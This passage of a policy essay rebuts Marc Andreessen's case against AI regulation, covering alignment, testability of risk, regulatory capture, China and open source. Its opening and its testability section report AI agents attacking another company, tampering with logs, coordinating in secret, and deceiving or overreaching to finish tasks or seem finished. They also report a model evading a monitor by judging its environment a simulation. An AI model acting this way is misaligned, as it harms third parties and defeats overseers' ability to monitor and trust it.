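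The incidents are also a fair test of trial and error, and the result is mixed. Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and the company couldn't find a single root cause in its training. One of its monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Newer models behave better. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Andreessen expects this kind of progress, but 30% is still a bad rate for a system with access to other people's computers.

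### Alignment and content moderation

Patel's other main complaint is that the essay confuses alignment with content moderation. Andreessen writes that people who feared extinction used the term "AI safety", while people worried about hate speech and misinformation use "AI alignment". He then asks whose values AI should align with, and concludes that alignment is a campaign by "thought police" to control what AI may say.

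He has the history wrong. Researchers worried about losing control of advanced AI were using the word "alignment" years before chatbots became popular, and the essay's link on the subject leads to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. More importantly, he merges the problem of getting an AI to pursue any chosen aim reliably with the question of who gets to choose the aim. The second is political, and his suspicions about it are reasonable, since a method that makes AI obedient will serve whoever controls it. But the Hugging Face break-in was a failure of alignment by anybody's values, because no political faction wanted a test agent to attack another company.

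### Can anyone test it?

Andreessen's second reason is that the extinction argument is unscientific. He asks, "What is the testable hypothesis?" and how we would know that we were getting into a danger zone. He told Thompson that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* extrapolates billions of years ahead and contains nothing that resembles engineering.

This is a fair demand, because nobody would be around to confirm a prediction of extinction, and "you can't prove it won't happen" is true of any imagined disaster. But the argument depends on smaller claims that people can check before any catastrophe. They can test whether models do things their developers tried to train out of them, whether models gather resources or resist being switched off when nobody asked them to, and whether models hide such behavior. They can also test whether this behavior becomes rarer or more common as models become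 more capable.

In a report written before the July incident, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them, or to seem to have finished. This finding supports the extinction argument. But METR also knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had taken such extreme steps to gain long-term power, and this counts against the argument on its most important point. If several more generations of stronger models did hard work without overstepping, even when they showed no sign of suspecting a test, the argument would be seriously weakened.

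Thompson asked Andreessen what would change his mind. Andreessen first responded by asking whether current systems were "seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth". Pressed again later, he said his mind would change if an AI started to do "incredibly devious things that it has decided to do", such as building its own chip plants or hiring a hitman to kill him. These are real tests, but most would be met too late, because an AI that could build chip plants without permission would already be very hard to stop. Doing "incredibly devious things" is an easier test to meet, and agents that coordinate in secret and tamper with logs come fairly close.

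Andreessen joked that a hostile AI in a laboratory in Sunnyvale couldn't take over the world because Nvidia had run out of chips. His serious point was that software depends on hardware that people make and sell. That dependence is less reassuring because the agents in July were already running on OpenAI's hardware.

He doesn't hold his own forecasts to the same standard. The essay says that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". If unemployment rose for ten years, he could still say that the new jobs were on their way, because he sets no deadline and names no measure. To make the claim testable, he would have to name a result that would prove him wrong, such as the share of adults with jobs falling by a fifth over a decade when AI is in wide use. His claim is no easier to falsify than predictions of extinction, though it has more historical support, because economies have absorbed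 many new machines, whereas no species has ever created something smarter than itself.

Thompson pointed out a similar tension between Andreessen's fairly sweeping view of AI's benefits and his claim to belong with people who distrust sweeping visions of the future. Andreessen replied that he expected the benefits to arrive a step at a time. He has since extended this argument to AI's dangers. According to the summary of his April 2026 conversation, a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he thinks utopians and doomers both expect change to come too fast in a messy world of 8 billion people. This objection is more sensible than the category error, but it is about timing. Licensing rules for hairdressers will slow the spread of AI through the economy, but they won't slow down an AI inside a laboratory, which is where the 2026 incidents began.

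### Cults and payrolls

Andreessen says he wouldn't normally question his opponents' motives, then offers three explanations for their warnings. Some people who build AI warn about it to make their work sound important, as he thinks Robert Oppenheimer did with the atomic bomb. Others are "paid to be doomers" as professional AI safety experts. The rest belong to a millenarian cult, a group that expects a sudden catastrophe followed by a purified world.

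Even if all this were true, it wouldn't show that AI is safe. People can believe a true thing for bad reasons, and someone who profits from a warning may still be right. Andreessen partly admits this just before he takes up extinction, when he writes that impugning the actors' motives isn't enough and that one should consider the arguments on their merits. One of Patel's readers defended Andreessen by saying that nobody can argue with a cult, so all one can do is warn others away. Another replied that you would still have to explain why AI won't kill us.

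Most people can't assess the technical arguments about AI risk, so they have to decide whom to trust, and it is sensible to ask what each speaker gains. Andreessen's advice to watch what AI builders do, not what they say, is therefore good. An executive who warns of extinction while racing to build the technology either doesn't fully believe the warning or thinks that somebody worse would build it otherwise. But the same standard applies to Andreessen, whose firm makes money from AI companies. It also means that people who have given something up deserve more trust. The essay links to a report on one of them, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left his job at Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

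Some of the essay's critics have no stake in promoting doom. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but still thinks Andreessen never answered the question. He also followed the essay's link for its claim that universities pay people to attack AI, and found Stanford researchers who had reported benefits as well as risks. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* comes from Point Nine, another venture capital firm. Its author admires Andreessen and would "genuinely LOVE" to hear a compelling counterargument, but found the essay "riddled with ad hominem arguments".

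Andreessen's comparison of AI doomers to a cult fits a few of them better than the rest. He takes the demand for airstrikes on data centres as typical of the movement, but the signatories of the one-sentence statement asked only that governments and others treat the risk as a priority. Doomers also aren't alone in expecting a transformation after which everything will be different, since Andreessen himself writes of "a straight spiral up to a material utopia".

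Besides his point about Thompson, Andreessen made a more careful argument about expertise. Many nuclear physicists were brilliant at physics but, in his view, "catastrophically bad" at predicting its effects on society, so he concluded that the inventors of AI deserve no special deference about the future. This is a good reason to discount a computer scientist's predictions about jobs or elections, but a much weaker reason to discount their views on whether a model will follow its instructions, which is a question in their own field.

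## Which dangers does he accept, and what policy does he want?

Andreessen accepts two dangers in the essay. He agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do harm, and he thinks the greatest risk of all is that China comes to dominate AI. Andreessen proposes five policies:

1. Large AI companies may build as fast as they can, but the government should not shield them from competition.
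2. Startups get the same freedom, and no government help.
3. Open-source AI, which anyone can download and change, faces no regulatory barriers at all.
4. Governments and companies work together to use AI against misuse, and against problems such as disease and malnutrition.
5. The West uses its companies, scientists and governments to make its own AI dominant, "including ultimately inside China itself".

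Under Andreessen's plan, government would leave AI developers alone but have a large role in defence and in the contest with China. Jacobs objected in his notes that Andreessen seems to welcome government as long as it pays people like him and doesn't regulate them.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen's case against regulation relies on a model that the economist Bruce Yandle set out in a 1983 article, "Bootleggers and Baptists". Yandle's example was the laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Politicians could quote the Baptists in public while helping the bootleggers, so a rule with both kinds of supporter had a good chance of passing.

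Andreessen moves the example to national Prohibition in the 1920s and adds that the bootleggers usually win. In the AI debate, he says the Baptists are the people who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers are the heads of AI companies, who would make more money if regulation kept out startups and open-source rivals. He expects regulatory capture, in which regulation ends up serving the firms it was meant to restrain.

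His evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He says the big banks co-opted it and are now "much, much larger". They are much larger in dollar terms. JPMorgan Chase's assets, for example, rose about 70%, from about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2008 to $3.7 trillion at the end of 2022. But the US economy grew by about three-quarters in dollar terms over the same period, so the bank did not grow relative to it. JPMorgan had also bought two failing rivals, Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, in 2008, before the law. Dodd-Frank didn't break up the biggest banks, and small banks find it harder to pay for compliance, but to support his claim Andreessen would have to show that the big banks would be smaller without the law.

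Even where the model fits, it only predicts who will gain from a rule, not whether the rule is a mistake. In the 1980s the chemical company DuPont backed international limits on CFCs, the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. It had a bootlegger's motive, since it stood to profit from selling substitutes, but the limits were still needed.

Legislators can also write rules that benefit the bootleggers less. California's 2025 law on advanced AI puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares nearly every startup. Andreessen doesn't consider such rules.

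### The firm's own interests

a16z makes money when AI companies grow, so it has a financial reason to oppose rules that would cost them money. A campaign against regulation can have its own Baptists, who sincerely believe that rules stifle progress, and its own bootleggers, who profit when there are none. Andreessen is plausibly both.

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published in July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. They backed Donald Trump for president the same month. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt finds the "little tech" label hollow because Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years. A Meta board member can still want good rules for startups, but some rules would help Meta and hurt startups, or the reverse.

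The two founders have since given $25 million each to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. A rival network, Public First, which Anthropic supports, wants stronger safeguards. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts political giving by AI companies and their leading figures at over $180 million, counting both sides.

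Leading the Future got little for its money. It spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The most the network spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who had called her "Data Center Darline", won.

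Most of the network's other spending that autumn went to safe seats. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Victories in the other races are poor evidence of influence. White (2026) says in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the AI and crypto groups' unbroken record came from races they were always going to win.

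The defeats make it harder for Andreessen's side to frighten legislators. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, and most Republicans whom Public First supported lost too, so the defeats don't prove that voters rejected his policies.

### Can defenders keep up?

Andreessen argues that existing law and defensive AI can handle misuse. Hacking, theft and making bioweapons are already crimes, so the police can pursue them without restricting the technology. He adds that the capabilities that make AI useful to attackers also make it useful to defenders.

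Andreessen wrote that every proposed bad use of AI he knew of was already illegal. But publishing fake sexual images of an adult without consent was not a federal crime until Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025. His plan allows for such gaps, since he also says that governments should ban new bad uses as they appear. A bigger problem with relying on criminal law is that it works best against people the police can catch, and many hackers work from countries that won't extradite them.

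Defensive AI has had its largest trial in software. By mid-November 2026, security researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but because the total has grown, that is now about 1,400 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 the year before.

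Defenders still want flaws to be found, provided that somebody fixes them. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume, as Krebs on Security reports in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). By contrast, few of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists those found by its AI, have been fixed. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4% were fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Some of the reports are probably too recent for a fix, but the gap is still very large.

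Andreessen is right that AI helps defenders, but they also need money and people. Microsoft can pay thousands of engineers to write and test security fixes, whereas many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. AI can draft a fix, but someone who knows the program still has to check that it doesn't break anything, and users have to install it.

Defenders also benefit from a head start. A company that keeps its strongest model private can let defenders look for flaws before attackers get access, but if it publishes the model, both get it on the same day. Andreessen's support for unrestricted open source therefore makes his defensive plan harder to carry out. His partner Ben Horowitz disagrees, and calls open models critical for security in *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), which discusses the growing pressure to restrict them. Open models do give small organisations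 defensive tools that no vendor can withdraw.

In biology the defender may be worse off. An attacker needs only one pathogen that spreads, and nobody can fix millions of human bodies overnight the way a software company can repair millions of computers. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but US regulators didn't authorise it until that December. Most of that time went on testing and manufacturing, which AI can't speed up nearly as much as design.

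Attackers face obstacles too, because they need a laboratory, materials and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for a dangerous sequence. This is a good defence, but a customer refused by one supplier can try another, so it works best when a rule requires every supplier to do it.

### China and open source

Andreessen says China's leaders see AI as a way to control their population and intend to spread that use of it abroad through 5G networks, development loans and apps such as TikTok. In response, he proposes Ronald Reagan's approach to the Cold War: "We win, they lose." Reagan also signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987 that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles, so his example supports negotiating as well as competing.

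The argument about China is useful in Washington. According to Fortune (2023), Andreessen said in July 2023 that conversations there change once China comes up, and people start to say that American AI has to succeed. This gives anyone who opposes regulation a reason to bring up China often, though it doesn't make the argument false.

Andreessen's goal of beating China in AI is hard to combine with unrestricted open source. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run it, including the Chinese army. This makes it harder for America to keep technology that China lacks, but it also helps American models spread worldwide, because people adopt what they can get for free. Andreessen wants both technological superiority and worldwide use, and he doesn't say which should take priority.

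The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they trail the best closed American models by some months. Taken literally, a ban on regulatory barriers to open source would also protect the use of Chinese models in American offices. The summary of a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026) blames the Biden administration for locking American innovation "behind walls" and warns that Chinese weights will shape how devices interpret subjects such as Tiananmen Square.

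The worry about values is reasonable, but the historical account is doubtful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sold access to their best models but kept them closed, while Meta published its models freely in the same years. In July 2024 an agency of Biden's Commerce Department advised against restricting open models.

The government has more control over chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips located in other countries. One of these labs, Moonshot, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs,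 distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In early December Congress was considering stricter controls.

Chip controls also weaken an argument in the essay. Andreessen writes that AI is only "math and code", so stopping its spread would take a world government with "jackbooted thugs in black helicopters". That is a fair description of what it would take to erase a model people have already downloaded. But training a leading model takes huge numbers of chips that very few companies can make, and governments can restrict the sale of those chips abroad with export licences.

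Patel agrees that a Chinese lead would be bad, partly because China might neglect alignment. One objection is that Beijing has its own reasons to want AI it can control. Andreessen himself told Fortune that the leadership's first priority is always to control the population, and such a government should especially fear AI that ignores orders. In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints.

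Wanting control doesn't guarantee getting it, especially in a race, so Patel could still be right to worry. But the objection is a reason not to assume that China would refuse any agreement on safety. It also shows how Patel's fear differs from Andreessen's, since Andreessen fears an AI that obeys Beijing perfectly.

### The dispute over pace in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading labs, and let the government block risky training. A company would also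 have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of this "speed limit".

David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). A year earlier, the summary of a16z's *David Sacks* (2025) had already accused certain AI companies of following a "regulatory capture playbook".

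In Amodei's plan, compulsory testing fits that description better than a compulsory wait does, because testing costs money, which a rich company can spare more easily than a startup. A wait would hurt the leaders most, because it gives their rivals time to catch up. A company trying to form a cartel would be unlikely to ask for one unless it expected the other rules to hold its rivals back even more.

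A confidential bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, is better evidence of regulatory capture. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, as Leading the Future wants to do. Anthropic said that wording was imprecise and promised to rewrite it. Andreessen warns only about companies capturing regulation by making it too expensive for rivals, but they can also capture it by keeping it weak.

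### Why he resists even narrow rules

Andreessen does not take the middle position of accepting a few rules for the most powerful models and opposing all others. In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, suggested a reason. On this account, Andreessen believes that public debate can't handle fine distinctions, so society can only speed up or slow down progress in housing, energy, AI and everything else together. Any warning about AI then slows progress in every field, so it makes sense to cheer for progress and not worry too much about whether each argument is sound.

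Mowshowitz thinks there is some truth in this and would turn the dial up almost everywhere. But he thinks people can win exceptions if enough of them insist, as they did when some Covid rules on masks and the outdoors became more sensible. He wants one for extinction risk.

This is a guess about Andreessen's motives, and it doesn't show whether he is right. But the essay gives it some support. Drawing on his experience of social media, he writes that "the slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability", because any system for restricting speech attracts demands for more restrictions. Someone who believes this will oppose even a good first rule for fear of those that would follow. His example of nuclear power in the interview also supports the guess.

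A slippery slope can also lead toward less regulation. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later.

Andreessen now has more influence over policy than he did in 2023. By June 2026, when he was interviewed at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, he was a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He and Girishankar discussed what government and business should each do to spread the gains from AI and make the losses survivable. Andreessen blamed slow progress on both regulation and a lack of infrastructure. Some of the resistance to building that infrastructure now comes directly from voters. Stan reports that in November they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

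He also co-leads a Federal Reserve task force on jobs and productivity. At a Fed conference in November, he repeated his view that regulation will keep AI out of much of the economy, and concluded that AI might not destroy many jobs or raise growth much (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). His forecast may be too gloomy, since the head of a large hospital group told the same conference that AI note-taking saves some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day.

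If Andreessen is right that rules hold back hospitals and schools, his case against slowing the leading labs is weaker. A 90-day delay to a new model would set software companies back somewhat, but most patients and pupils would hardly notice it, because the same rules would hold back hospitals and schools either way.
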